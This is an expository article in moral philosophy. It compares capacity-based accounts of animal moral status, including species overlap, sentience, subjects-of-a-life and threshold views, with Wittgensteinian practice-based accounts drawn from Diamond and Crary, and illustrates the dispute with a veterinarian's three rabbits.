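# Capacity-based and practice-based accounts of animal moral status, and whether they can be combined

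## What the dispute is about

Animal ethics is the part of moral philosophy concerned with how people ought to treat other animals, and why. Many of its disputes are between philosophers who agree that animals matter but disagree about what makes them matter. Some think it is something about the animal itself, such as its ability to feel pain. Others think it is the life that people and animals share, in which people keep some animals as pets and eat others.

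Linder's Vienna doctoral thesis, *Pets, Patients and Practical Reasoning* (2026), illustrates the disagreement with a veterinarian who meets three rabbits in one day. One is her daughter's pet, one is a patient at her clinic, and one is eating the vegetables in her garden. All three can eat the same food, enjoy the same things and suffer the same injuries, and they don't differ in biology or psychology. The dispute is about whether she owes them different things.

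She might well think so. She has a professional responsibility for the patient, the pet belongs to her family, and the third rabbit is a nuisance that spoils her Sunday mornings. A critic can answer that these are facts about her and her customs, and have no bearing on how she ought to act. Linder calls pet, patient and pest "ordinary conceptions", or everyday ways of seeing an animal, and asks whether they carry any moral weight. *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon 2015) starts from the same pattern in mice. People name and cherish their pet mice, handle laboratory mice carefully and in batches before the experiments that kill them, and destroy the mice they regard as pests.

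The rabbit example needs adjusting, because only the wild rabbit is doing any damage, and anyone may have a reason to stop a rabbit from eating the lettuces, whatever their theory of animals. If the pet gets out of its hutch and eats the same lettuces, the veterinarian will carry it back indoors, whereas she may consider a trap for the wild rabbit. The rabbits now have equal capacities and do equal damage, and the remaining difference is that one is a pet and the other a pest. The theories differ on whether that can justify the trap.

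### Moral status

Philosophers usually call mattering morally "moral status". In *Moral Status: Obligations to Persons and Other Living Things* (1997), Mary Anne Warren defines a being with moral status as "an entity toward which moral agents have, or can have, moral obligations", which Delon calls a classic definition. Moral agents are those who can recognise obligations and act on them, as most adult humans can. Warren adds that agents may not treat such a being just as they please. They must give weight to its needs, interests or well-being because its needs matter in their own right, and not merely because protecting the being benefits others.

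A vandal who slashes a painting wrongs its owner but not the painting. The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* explains that a painting has no interests because nothing can go well or badly for it, whereas a great deal can go badly for a bird. Warren's definition, however, leaves open where moral status comes from, so philosophers can accept it whether they trace that status to the capacity for pain or to a shared way of life.

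People often run three questions together here: whether a being counts at all, how much it counts, and what in particular others owe it.

A rabbit counts morally if and only if someone can wrong it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* calls this moral considerability, and treats the weight of an animal's claims as a separate question. Philosophers disagree about that weight. Some think moral status comes in degrees, so that there might be a strong reason not to kill a dog and only a very weak one not to kill a fish. Others hold that all beings with moral status have the same status.

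Comparisons of this kind are easy to misread, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. Suppose a rabbit loses much less by dying than a human adult does. Then there is a stronger reason to save the human, even if the two have the same moral status, because the human benefits more from being saved. The strength of a reason to help a being is therefore poor evidence of its moral status.

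The fact that an animal counts morally does not settle what exactly people owe it, either. Someone who is certain that every sentient animal (one that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences) deserves consideration still cannot tell from that alone whether eating meat is wrong. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) notes, she would also have to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against others. What is owed can differ widely even within a single theory. The chapter *Moral Status*, for example, grants status to all sentient beings and gives equal weight to their comparable interests, but it reserves for some of them the rights that would forbid sacrificing one individual for a greater gain to others.

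Warren thought that many obligations rest on something other than moral status, such as a promise or a personal relationship. The veterinarian can therefore accept that the garden rabbit counts as much as the other two and still think that she owes antibiotics to her patient but not to the garden rabbit.

### Duties, properties and reasons

A duty is direct when an agent owes it to the animal, and indirect when it concerns the animal but the agent owes it to someone else. Immanuel Kant's example, from his lectures on ethics in the 1780s, is a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thought the man violates no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, and that a person who is cruel to animals also becomes hard toward people.

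This makes the dog's protection depend on how human psychology happens to work. Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, borrows the philosopher Mary Midgley's counterexample of a shepherd who can prove that he treats people better when he takes out his temper on his dogs. If the only objection to cruelty is its effect on how people treat one another, nobody can object to what this shepherd does. Crary is a leading critic of capacity-based accounts, but she agrees with their defenders that people have direct duties to animals, so both sides disagree with Kant.

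A property is intrinsic if a perfect duplicate would share it, and extrinsic if it depends on surroundings, history or relations. Imagine a perfect copy of the pet rabbit, set down in a field. The copy feels pain exactly as the original does, so the capacity for pain is intrinsic. But the copy is nobody's pet, and it is much easier to harm because there are foxes nearby and it has no hutch. Being a pet and being vulnerable are therefore extrinsic properties. Delon emphasizes vulnerability, which plainly seems relevant to how one should treat an animal, even though it depends partly on things outside the animal.

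In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) calls a reason agent-neutral if it potentially applies to anyone, and agent-relative if it applies only to those who stand in a certain relation. For example, everyone has a reason not to kick Delon's cat, but Delon, who rescued and adopted her, also has reasons to look after her that a stranger in another city does not have.

McMahan holds that only intrinsic properties can confer moral status and give rise to agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone. Relations, in his view, give reasons only to those who stand in them. Delon denies that only intrinsic properties can play this role. Vulnerability is a difficult case for McMahan's view, because an animal's exposure to harm is extrinsic but may still give any passer-by a reason to protect it.

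Some of this disagreement is about the word "status". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status counts only impartial reasons as part of that status. On that usage, a parent has two reasons not to kill her child, one from the child's status and one from being its parent. Similarly, the rabbit in the clinic cannot gain status by becoming a patient, though it can gain a claim on the veterinarian. Warren's definition does not explicitly limit status to impartial reasons. Two philosophers could therefore agree on everything the veterinarian should do and still disagree about how much of it to count as a matter of status.

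### Moral individualism

Much of the debate centers on a thesis that the American philosopher James Rachels named moral individualism in *Created from Animals* (1990), a book about the moral implications of Darwinism. Rachels held that the way one treats an individual must be justified by "his own particular characteristics" and not by the groups he belongs to. He was arguing against the belief that humans deserve special consideration simply for being human. If a characteristic makes it wrong to treat a human in a certain way, consistency requires objecting to the same treatment of an animal that has that characteristic. Defenders of moral individualism usually add the argument from species overlap, which holds that no morally relevant capacity is found in all humans and in no other animal.

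The word "characteristics" is broad enough to cover both the clinic rabbit's ability to feel pain and its being under a veterinarian's care. Later writers used it more narrowly. Crary defines moral individualism as the claim that only a creature's individual capacities, such as its ability to suffer or to direct its own life, can call for treating it in a particular way. Monsó and Grimm (2019), in *An Alternative to the Orthodoxy in Animal Ethics?*, object that Crary never explains this change, and they find the same narrowing in Delon and Todd May. They also note that Rachels offered a rule for justifying differences in treatment, which Crary turned into a doctrine about what gives a being moral status.

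They are right about the wording, but Crary does mention individualists who allow relational characteristics to matter. She says that even these individualists let only intrinsic characteristics confer status. That accurately describes McMahan, who was himself unsure whether Rachels meant to exclude relations.

On the strict reading, only capacities matter, and the veterinarian has no more reason to favour the pet than the pest. On the looser reading, which Linder finds in McMahan, capacities are enough to give all three rabbits a basic claim on her, and her relations with two of them may add to that claim. The looser reading is easier to believe, but pets and patients are also groups, and Rachels had ruled out group membership. Anyone who accepts "she is my patient" as a reason but rejects "she is a member of my species" has to explain the difference. McMahan answers that the bond between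 parent and child is close and personal, while sharing a species is purely biological, more like sharing a race.

### What a ground is

Both sides speak of what "grounds" moral status or a duty, and the word has at least three uses. It can refer to what makes a duty exist, what justifies someone in judging that she has it, or how she came to understand it. For example, a veterinarian has a duty to anaesthetise a rabbit before she operates. The duty presumably exists because the rabbit would otherwise be in pain. Evidence, such as the way rabbits behave when something hurts them, justifies her judgement that she has the duty. She came to understand it through teachers, a clinic, and years of hearing people talk about animals as patients. The same distinction applies to a rabbit's fever. A thermometer justifies her belief that the rabbit has a fever, and a lecturer taught her to read the thermometer,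 but neither caused the fever.

Claims about different kinds of ground need not conflict. McMahan's claim about intrinsic properties concerns what makes reasons exist, whereas Rachels's thesis concerns how to justify a judgement. Cora Diamond, Raimond Gaita and Crary, who draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, are mainly concerned with understanding. According to *We Are Human Beings, and We Value Human Life* (Burley, 2020), they think that recognising an animal as something that calls for a moral response is part of coming to understand what an animal is.

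A defender of capacities could accept this as a remark about how people learn, but Burley makes the stronger claim that the recognition is logically prior to establishing any particular capacity. On this view, someone who first lists a rabbit's capacities in morally neutral terms and then asks whether the rabbit matters has started in the wrong place. Linder claims less for ordinary conceptions, which in the thesis help an agent make sense of her actions but do not by themselves justify them.

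Capacity-based accounts hold that a being's own capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain, ground its moral status. Since the three rabbits have the same capacities, they have the same status, whatever the veterinarian calls them.

According to practice-based accounts, moral status, or our grasp of it, depends on shared practices and the concepts used in them. Practices are learned ways of acting and speaking that have their own standards. On this view, the veterinarian learns what she owes a pet or a patient by taking part in a life where people keep pets and treat patients. She could not learn this from a list of the rabbits' capacities.

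## The case for grounding moral status in capacities

If a trap breaks a garden rabbit's leg, the injury hurts as much as it would hurt a pet rabbit, even if people regard the garden rabbit as a pest. Defenders of capacity-based accounts think this is most of what a veterinarian needs to know.

Few people would deny that a rabbit's pain counts for something, but many believe that every human being matters far more than any rabbit. The best-known argument for capacity-based accounts starts from how hard it is to justify that belief.

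### The argument from species overlap

People who set humans above other animals often cite a capacity such as language, rationality or moral responsibility. Yet infants do not have these capacities, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever capacity one picks to set humans above other animals, some humans lack it, or have no more of it than some animals do.
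2. It would be wrong to kill those humans for food or to use them in harmful experiments.
3. Belonging to the human species makes no moral difference in itself. (This is the premise that rivals deny.)
4. If it is wrong to treat one individual in a certain way, it is wrong to treat another in that way too, unless there is a morally relevant difference between them.
5. So, unless some other relevant difference turns up, it is wrong to kill or experiment on animals whose capacities match those of the humans in question.

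"Some other relevant difference" might be a special relationship, since humans may owe more to one another because they love one another or feel solidarity. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* applies the argument to relationships too. Some orphans and elderly people have no such relationships, and nobody thinks that this makes it acceptable to mistreat them. Many philosophers call the argument the "argument from marginal cases", a name that Animal Ethics rejects because the humans in question are fully human and very numerous.

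The argument demands only consistency, which one could achieve by treating those humans as badly as people now treat animals, but hardly anyone is willing to do that. According to McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), philosophers brought people with cognitive disabilities into the debate because most people are sure that it would be wrong to sacrifice them, and that conviction could serve as a fixed point from which to criticise common beliefs about animals.

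Peter Singer defends the claim that species is irrelevant by comparing species with race. A racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race, and someone who puts humans first just because they are human does the same for his own species. Singer and others call this bias speciesism, but calling a preference for humans speciesist is no substitute for arguing that it is unjustified. In *What Is Speciesism?*, Horta (2010) defines speciesism as *unjustified* disadvantageous treatment or consideration of those outside a species, and he accepts that if human interests do count for more, favouring them is not speciesist.

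Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon have each argued that species matters in a less direct way. They hold that a human who lacks the usual capacities still belongs to a kind whose normal members have them, and so has the status that goes with that kind. McMahan replies that a feature most members share need not be part of every member's nature. He imagines that original sin is real and that humans deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God made one woman without the sin. She has never heard of Jesus. McMahan thinks a just God would not send her to Hell for belonging to a sinful kind.

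The example is good, but it concerns punishment, and most people already think guilt is individual. Someone could hold that punishment must depend on the individual's guilt while protection extends to every member of a kind. In *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, Jones uses another of McMahan's examples, a chimpanzee to whom gene therapy has given the mind of a human person. This "Superchimp" would surely deserve the status of a person, although typical chimpanzees have no such capacities. The example shows that a being can have high status without belonging to the right species, but it leaves open whether belonging to the right species is ever enough.

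So neither example refutes the species membership view, but its defenders still need to explain why the abilities of typical humans should affect what people owe to a human who lacks them. Fasel, in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, makes rights depend on species to keep all humans equal, and then extends rights beyond the human species, so defenders of the view need not be trying to privilege humans.

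### Four accounts of the capacity that matters

The overlap argument does not identify which capacity grounds moral status. On Singer's account, a being has interests that count morally if and only if it is sentient. His principle of equal consideration of interests requires agents to give equal weight to the like interests of every being their actions affect. A rabbit's toothache therefore counts as much as a person's if it is equally bad.

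Giving interests equal weight can require different treatment. Midgley objects that species matters in a way that race does not, because nobody can look after an animal properly without knowing how much water, company or space its kind needs. Horta answers with the example of two equally ill hospital patients, one with liver disease and one with heart disease. Doctors who take their interests equally seriously will give them different treatments. Mental complexity also matters on Singer's view, because anticipation, detailed memory and a better grasp of what is happening can all affect how much someone suffers.

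Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges an action by how far it satisfies or frustrates interests overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals describes a human family that painlessly kills a wild seal for food during a hard winter. If the seal has no interest in its own future, a utilitarian may find nothing wrong with the killing.

Tom Regan rejected utilitarianism and argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that many animals have rights. His criterion for having rights is being the "subject of a life", which requires more than consciousness. Jones quotes the whole list: beliefs and desires, perception, memory, a sense of one's own future, an emotional life, preferences, an ability to pursue goals, an identity over time, and a welfare that does not depend on one's usefulness to others. Regan thought all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, and that nobody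 may treat them as mere resources. Suppose killing ten rabbits painlessly would yield a drug that saves a thousand people. A utilitarian would weigh the losses against the gains, whereas Regan would forbid the experiment.

McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, restates his two-tier account, which is mainly about killing and is based on psychological capacities such as self-consciousness and rationality. Individuals with enough of these capacities are above what he calls the threshold of respect, and wrongfully killing any one of them is as bad as wrongfully killing any other. Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing depends on the individual's "time-relative interest" in staying alive, which is roughly how much good its future holds, discounted if little memory or planning connects it to that future. Rabbits are presumably below the threshold, so on this account killing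 one is less serious than killing a person.

Christine Korsgaard starts from Kant, who thought that rationality gives persons their worth and classed animals as things. She agrees with him that only humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. She thinks this explains why humans have duties, but not to whom they owe them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that much of what people want others to respect, such as their desire to avoid pain, comes from their animal nature. A rabbit has such concerns too. It has a good of its own, because things can go well or badly from its point of view, and people who expect others to respect their natural good should respect the rabbit's.

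A stricter Kantian could answer that a person's wish to avoid pain deserves respect because a rational being has endorsed it, and no rational being has endorsed the rabbit's. Korsgaard replies by appealing to the experience of hearing an animal cry out. She thinks people cannot hear such cries as mere noise, just as they cannot hear a person's words that way. This argument is persuasive about pain, but it is less clear how far it extends to things that are good for an animal but that the animal does not cry out for, such as a longer life.

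All four accounts give the veterinarian a reason not to maim the garden rabbit, but they differ on killing it painlessly. Regan's theory would rule this out if the rabbit is the subject of a life, while Singer's may allow it if the killing frustrates few interests.

### Intrinsic properties and the Martian test

The capacities on these lists are all intrinsic, so on McMahan's view they can give rise to agent-neutral reasons. A rabbit's ability to suffer does not depend on who is nearby, and it can give reasons to strangers as well as to the rabbit's owner.

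Scanlon also suggested that merely being "of human born" gives people a strong reason to treat someone as they treat other humans. McMahan replies that this reason would apply only to humans. Martians who understood morality would have no such tie to humanity. They might still have to protect a human with very limited capacities, but only as they might have to protect someone's pet, out of respect for the people who care about her.

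Delon quotes a test from McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that uses the same Martians. To find out what people owe an animal, one imagines a human being with about the same mental capacities as the animal and asks what morally sensitive Martians, with no special relation to her, would owe her because of her intrinsic nature. On this test, people owe the animal at least that much. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for the Martians to farm her should therefore think it wrong to farm the animal.

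In her blog post *Number 9, Number 9, Number 9* (2009), Jean Kazez is amused by the idea that she must consult her convictions about Martians to learn what she owes cats and dogs. She then concedes that the idea may not be so absurd, because people's predispositions toward animals are so complicated.

The test helps to discount loyalty, but it may not isolate intrinsic properties. Vulnerability remains a difficult case, since even an impartial Martian would have a reason to rescue a pet rabbit abandoned among foxes. McMahan could reply that the foxes matter only because the rabbit can suffer and die, so its capacities still ground the reason. That reply is plausible, but the test does not establish it. The test shows at most that reasons that apply to everyone can't depend on a special relation to the agent. They could still depend on other extrinsic properties.

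Delon complains that moral individualists rarely argue for excluding extrinsic properties, but he finds their motive understandable and quotes the philosopher Lori Gruen on it. People have long used extrinsic considerations such as popularity, usefulness and social prejudice to shut out members of other groups. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of relations, though it can't show that they are all irrelevant.

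### Whether status comes in degrees

Memory, rationality and perhaps sentience come in degrees, and Shelly Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that moral status does too. He reasons that some individuals have more of the features that make a being count morally, or have them in more sophisticated forms, and that these individuals should count for more unless something special prevents it. People would then have a higher status than dogs, and dogs a higher one than fish.

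Kagan calls the egalitarian alternative "unitarianism", because it allows only one moral status. Unitarians can agree that it is usually worse to kill a person than a rabbit, since the person usually loses more. They disagree with Kagan when the losses are equal. If a woman and a rabbit have equally bad toothache for an hour, unitarians think the two pains matter equally, while Kagan thinks the woman's matters more. Kagan thinks intuitions about a certain type of thought experiment support him, but Lloyd (2021) challenges that claim in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*.

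Egalitarians can also accuse Kagan of counting the same capacities twice. Foresight already makes many harms worse for a person, who may dread an operation for weeks. It is hard to see why her greater mental capacities should also give her pain extra weight.

Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, proposes levels of status that avoid part of this problem because they rest on an animal's vulnerability and developmental needs rather than on greater worth. A chimpanzee can probably relive past events and may suffer lifelong trauma after abuse in infancy, whereas a frog probably can do neither. An egalitarian could accept much of this without levels of status by saying that the chimpanzee has more at stake.

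A hierarchy is also difficult to confine to animals. Humans differ in mental ability, and Animal Ethics points out that if respect depended on intellect, the interests of Einstein and Leonardo da Vinci would deserve more attention than other people's. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. His first answer is that the differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly, so people can justifiably ignore them. He knows that many readers will still dislike the idea that some adults have a slightly lower status than others, and he also proposes simplifying the levels in practice. McMahan considers a similar view, on which moral protections grow steadily with psychological capacity, and finds it "profoundly counterintuitive".

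### Condemning a practice that everyone accepts

Singer and Kagan disagree about how much a hen's pain matters, but neither thinks the answer depends on what people think of hens. If everyone in a society approved of keeping hens in tiny cages, the hens would suffer just as much and the objection to the cages would be just as strong. This is probably the greatest attraction of capacity-based accounts. A critic of a universal practice can point to what it does to the animals, without having to find some other practice that conflicts with it.

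McMahan points out that in the fairly recent past, societies left many people with severe cognitive disabilities neglected and out of sight in dismal institutions. If practices conferred moral status, those people would have had a lower status then than they would have today. McMahan finds this plainly unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree.

Regan's theory condemns eating, hunting and experimenting on animals that have rights, whatever the local culture. Utilitarians usually condemn factory farming too, but their verdict depends on comparing harms. Producers in the United States raise and slaughter an estimated eight billion animals a year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and utilitarians argue that these animals suffer more than people would from having to change their diets and businesses. Even Kagan, who thinks that animals count for less than people, calls their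 current treatment "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He admits that unitarians can condemn it more easily, and that a careful argument from his own view would require a detailed theory of how much animals count.

On a capacity-based account, a practice wrongs animals only if they have the capacity that grounds moral status. On Kant's theory, that capacity is rationality, which hens lack, so keeping them in tiny cages would not wrong them.

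### Choosing one capacity over another

We can choose between sentience and rationality by asking which of them explains why an individual matters. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, require such an explanation from any property said to confer moral status. Sentience does well by this standard because pain is bad for whoever feels it, which gives others an intelligible reason not to cause it. Rationality may explain why people should respect one another's choices, but it is hard to see why an animal's inability to reason should make its pain unimportant.

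Sentience explains other wrongs less well. Some philosophers who think only pleasure and pain matter for an animal's welfare have proposed engineering farm animals that cannot feel pain. Anyone who thinks there would still be something wrong with farming them may need to appeal to another capacity. Several writers suggest agency. Jeff Sebo, for instance, argues that many animals experience things as calling for a certain response and act on those experiences, and that all such agents have a right to life, liberty and property.

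A defender of sentience can reply that sentience determines whether an animal counts morally, while its other capacities help determine what people owe it. Singer treats memory and anticipation in a similar way. This reply weakens the idea that one capacity grounds everything, but it is probably right, since a solitary lizard and a chimpanzee can both feel pain, but only the chimpanzee is likely to need companions.

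Another problem is how philosophers test their proposals. They often reject rationality as the criterion because it excludes infants, so they must have been certain that infants matter before they settled on any capacity. Critics may conclude that the capacity is an afterthought. Defenders can reply that this certainty is evidence and that the capacity explains it. This reply is fair, but the theory still depends on convictions that people did not derive from it.

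Valadez doubts that sentience is a single capacity. One piece of evidence comes from Natua, a bottlenose dolphin who earned food by telling high sounds from low ones. As the experimenters made the sounds harder to distinguish, they gave him a way to skip a trial, and he used it on difficult trials, apparently because he knew that he was unsure. Many sentient animals probably lack this awareness of their own minds.

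Valadez uses this evidence against Alasdair Cochrane, who holds that all sentient animals have equal moral worth. Cochrane objects to basing moral worth on moral agency because people have that capacity to different degrees, and it is unclear why their worth should not vary with it. Valadez replies that sentience also varies in degree, so Cochrane's view faces the same difficulty.

### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

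If moral equality does not come in degrees but the capacity it depends on does, an individual must reach some threshold of that capacity to be an equal. McMahan lists seven objections to his own threshold and considers them all powerful. Several concern where it is set. A child's mind develops gradually, so it is implausible that she suddenly becomes everyone's moral equal. A threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees, and one high enough to exclude all animals excludes young children too. It is also puzzling that differences in capacity matter so much at the threshold but not at all above it.

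McMahan considers adding a middle tier, in which an individual's protection against being sacrificed for others grows with its capacities. A child would then approach equality gradually instead of in a sudden leap. Several of his other objections remain, however, and he suspects that the belief in human equality rests on "distressingly insecure foundations".

Floris and Timmer think it is a mistake to reply, as many do, that such thresholds are vague but not arbitrary. The reply compares them to tallness, since some people are clearly tall even though nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall. Floris and Timmer call a threshold arbitrary if there is no sufficient reason to put it at one degree of a capacity rather than a slightly different one, and vague if, for some range of degrees, there is no fact about whether an individual has the status. But a vague range has edges,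 and there is no better reason to put an edge in one place than in another. The laws of nature explain why water freezes at a definite temperature, but no law of nature explains why a certain amount of autonomy is enough for full moral status and slightly less is not.

Their own solution is to accept that thresholds are arbitrary and make moral status depend less on them. Status may rise moderately at the threshold, but any large difference in status between individuals on opposite sides must come mainly from how far each is from it.

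Floris and Timmer's view implies that persons can't be both equal in status and vastly superior to animals such as dolphins. Suppose that the relevant capacity runs from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and that a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. On the view they reject, status might jump from 4 for the dolphin to 10 for the child, but on theirs the child's status can be only moderately higher than the dolphin's. If all persons are equal, the adult has the same status as the child, so the adult's status can also be only moderately higher than the dolphin's. Floris and Timmer keep equality, and they conclude that entertainment or a modest medical improvement can't justify harming dolphins or apes.

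The argument is valid for theories that rest equality on a single capacity, but a defender of human superiority could look for a second basis. Unlike a dolphin, for example, a three-year-old will normally become an adult with full capacities. The argument also supports a much weaker conclusion about animals far below the threshold. Floris and Timmer state their conclusion about nonhuman animals in general, but a rabbit is so far down the scale that it could still have a far lower status than any person.

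Singer's view largely escapes the problem, because it holds that any degree of sentience is enough to count. Floris and Timmer criticise theories that say the same of autonomy. They argue that it is unclear what the smallest possible amount of autonomy would be, and that if any amount gave full equality, human adults would be on a par with a creature that makes one simple choice a decade, about lunch. They allow that consciousness may be different, since it is more plausible that certain combinations of simpler properties just produce it. The lunch example is also a weak objection to Singer, who asks only that like interests get equal weight. A barely sentient creature's pain would count as much as anyone else's equally bad pain, but the creature might never feel pain as bad as that of a broken leg.

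## The case for starting from shared practices and concepts

Singer, Regan and McMahan disagree about which capacity matters, but all three assume that people already know what a human being or a rabbit is, and only have to work out which of its features matter morally. Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, argues against Singer and Regan that this is the wrong place to begin. She is a vegetarian and agrees with them that animals feel pain and that people treat them callously, but she thinks their arguments make it hard to see what is important in people's relations with animals, or with one another.

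Diamond's approach comes from Wittgenstein, who advised anyone puzzled about the meaning of a word to look at how people use it. Crary explains in *Animals* that Wittgenstein meant this advice as a cure, rather than a theory of meaning, for philosophers who think they must set aside the sensitivities of ordinary speakers before they can judge what words mean. Someone could know the biology of every rabbit in the veterinarian's clinic, for example, and still not understand the word "pet" if he had never seen anyone name a rabbit, let it into the house or mourn it. Diamond thinks the same is true of "human being" and "animal" as people use them in moral thought.

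### Why people do not eat their dead

People do not eat their dead or their amputated limbs, except in cases of extreme need or in special rituals. This is true even when someone has died in a car accident and the flesh is perfectly good. Diamond begins with these facts because people who argue about animal rights usually skip them and ask why we do not kill one another for food.

A reluctance to kill cannot directly explain why people do not eat the dead, because the person is already dead. A reluctance to cause distress cannot explain it either. The thought of being eaten after death would distress many people, but only because of what they take eating a dead person to be. Stamping on someone's toe is different, because the pain itself is a reason not to do it.

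Suppose that lightning kills a cow. Nobody has made it suffer or taken its life for meat, so Singer's and Regan's arguments give a vegetarian no reason not to eat it. Diamond thinks Singer and Regan therefore face a dilemma. If they want to show that eating meat is morally like eating human flesh, they have to say that only squeamishness keeps people from eating their dead. If they instead admit that a person is simply not something to eat, they can no longer treat the cow's right not to be killed as the main issue, because a right not to be killed doesn't explain why people don't eat their dead.

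Funerals raise the same difficulty. A two-day-old child can do little that a puppy can't, yet people think a funeral is appropriate if the child dies but not if the puppy does. Different capacities may help to explain why nobody demands votes for dogs, but they don't explain why a funeral seems appropriate only for the child.

Diamond's next example is naming. In Charles Dickens's novel *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a pupil at his school "Girl number twenty". He treats her as though a human being were the kind of thing one numbers, but he does not deprive her of something she has an interest in, as he would if he cheated her out of an inheritance. Diamond thinks calling this "morally wrong" misdescribes it, because people normally call an act wrong once they have a firm grasp of what kind of being it affects, and giving names is part of how they come to have that grasp.

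Pets also have names and come indoors, and people talk to them in ways they don't talk to cows. On Diamond's account, this gives a pet "some part of the character of a person". People who ate their pets would not have pets in the same sense of the word. Yet no capacity sets pets apart as a class, and the daughter's rabbit has no more interest in having a name than the garden rabbit does.

Diamond's main conclusion from these cases is that naming people, holding funerals for them, not eating them and having duties to them all help to determine what sort of concept "human being" is. She denies that these duties follow from what human beings are or are justified by it. The idea of an animal has a similar source, since children learn the difference between people and animals partly by sitting at a table where people eat animals. Research on apes that learn signs may show that the differences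 in ability are smaller than people thought, but Diamond thinks it cannot overturn people's idea of *the* difference, because they formed that idea fully aware of the obvious similarities.

Corpses and newborns support Diamond's view well, because the usual capacities are absent or slight. She also makes the much stronger claim that capacities do not explain the duty not to hurt an animal. She denies that one can point at something and say that, whatever concepts it falls under, it can suffer and so one ought not to make it suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found her denial so clearly false that he thought she could not mean it literally. She replied that the statement about suffering gets its force from what people already understand by "human being" and "animal".

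Bennett's reaction is easy to share. A walker who finds an unfamiliar creature writhing in a trap has a reason to free it even before she knows what it is. Diamond may be right that only someone brought up among people who respond to suffering would see the creature's suffering as a reason to help. But that concerns how the walker came to understand the duty, and the creature's pain could still be the source of the duty.

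### Animals as fellow creatures

Diamond thinks comparing capacities is the wrong way to argue for animals, and she finds another way in a poem by Walter de la Mare about a titmouse that comes to feed on a hanging nut and then flies off. De la Mare calls the bird a "tiny son of life". Diamond takes this to present the bird as a fellow creature, which is not a biological category. A fellow creature shares with people the condition of being alive for a while and then dying, and people may seek its company.

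On this idea, people extend to animals several concepts that they first apply to one another. Feeding birds in winter is something like charity, and giving a hunted animal a sporting chance is something like fairness. Respect for an animal's independent life leads some people to feel that circus tricks are an indignity. Diamond thinks that pity, beyond its most primitive forms, depends on knowing what it is for one person to beg another to relent. In her view, people who hear an animal's appeal are hearing it speak, in a way, as a fellow human being would.

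People can see animals as fellow creatures without being vegetarians. A friend of Diamond's raised pigs, gave them a good life, and shot and butchered them himself while his children helped and talked about it. She contrasts this with picking up one of the billions of chicken breasts in American supermarket freezers. People who eat their fellow creatures typically think they must hunt them fairly or raise them without ill-treatment, which is incompatible with treating an animal as just a stage in the production of meat. When people call certain animals "vermin", as a gardener might call a rabbit, they withdraw some of this regard from them. But the word only makes sense to people who think that animals in general are not mere things.

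Diamond uses a story from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, to show how such a perception can change what someone does. Orwell had gone to the front to shoot fascists, but he could not fire at a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature. Diamond says that someone else might have fired and still understood why Orwell did not. She thinks images of animals as fellow creatures work in the same way but are much less compelling. She quotes a vegetarian poem that is meant to make parents uncomfortable in this way by reminding them that they give their children stories about Peter Rabbit and then serve the children his leg.

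Diamond admits that this approach cannot move someone who never responds to animals as fellow creatures. She thinks Singer has the same problem, because an abstract principle of equality will not move such a person either. That is probably true, but it does not make the two approaches equally vulnerable, because Singer claims that everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, and this could be true even of people whom no argument will move.

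McMahan asks why regard for animals should be an echo of regard for human beings. People might instead directly value what they share with every creature that has a life to lead and can suffer. He also complains that Stephen Mulhall's similar view, with its talk of fellow creatures, gives little guidance. It may give reason to condemn the worst factory farms, but its implications for better ones, or for Diamond's friend and his pigs, are unclear. Diamond herself says she has only shown the direction in which to look for a reason not to eat meat.

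### McMahan's reply to the argument about the dead

McMahan agrees that a moral individualist will struggle to justify how differently people treat human and animal corpses, but he thinks the practices may be at fault. He would not eat his own dog if it died naturally, partly because of his relation to it but also out of respect for the dog's own nature. So eating a cow killed by lightning may also be objectionable, though less so than killing a cow for food.

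He also thinks that the rule against eating people may be weaker than it seems. He would try to eat a piece of human flesh if a lunatic threatened to kill his dog otherwise. And if eating a small part of a corpse turned out to lengthen life, he expects that people would soon have no more qualms about it than they have about organ transplants.

Diamond might answer that he has not understood what a human being is. McMahan replies that people can coherently discuss a society that approves of cannibalism, for instance because it has large medical benefits. This seems to show that Diamond's moral commitments are not built into the concept of a human being. People who discuss married bachelors, by contrast, soon find that they are talking nonsense.

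McMahan's reply refutes the claim that "human being" simply means, among other things, "not to be eaten", which is nearly how Monsó and Grimm summarise Diamond's view. But Diamond allows for rituals and extreme need, so she cannot think that approved cannibalism is inconceivable. She holds that eating a dead person has a significance that eating a dead cow lacks, and McMahan's own example fits this rather well. The people he imagines will eat a small part of a corpse only for the prospect of a longer life, whereas nobody needs that prospect to eat beef.

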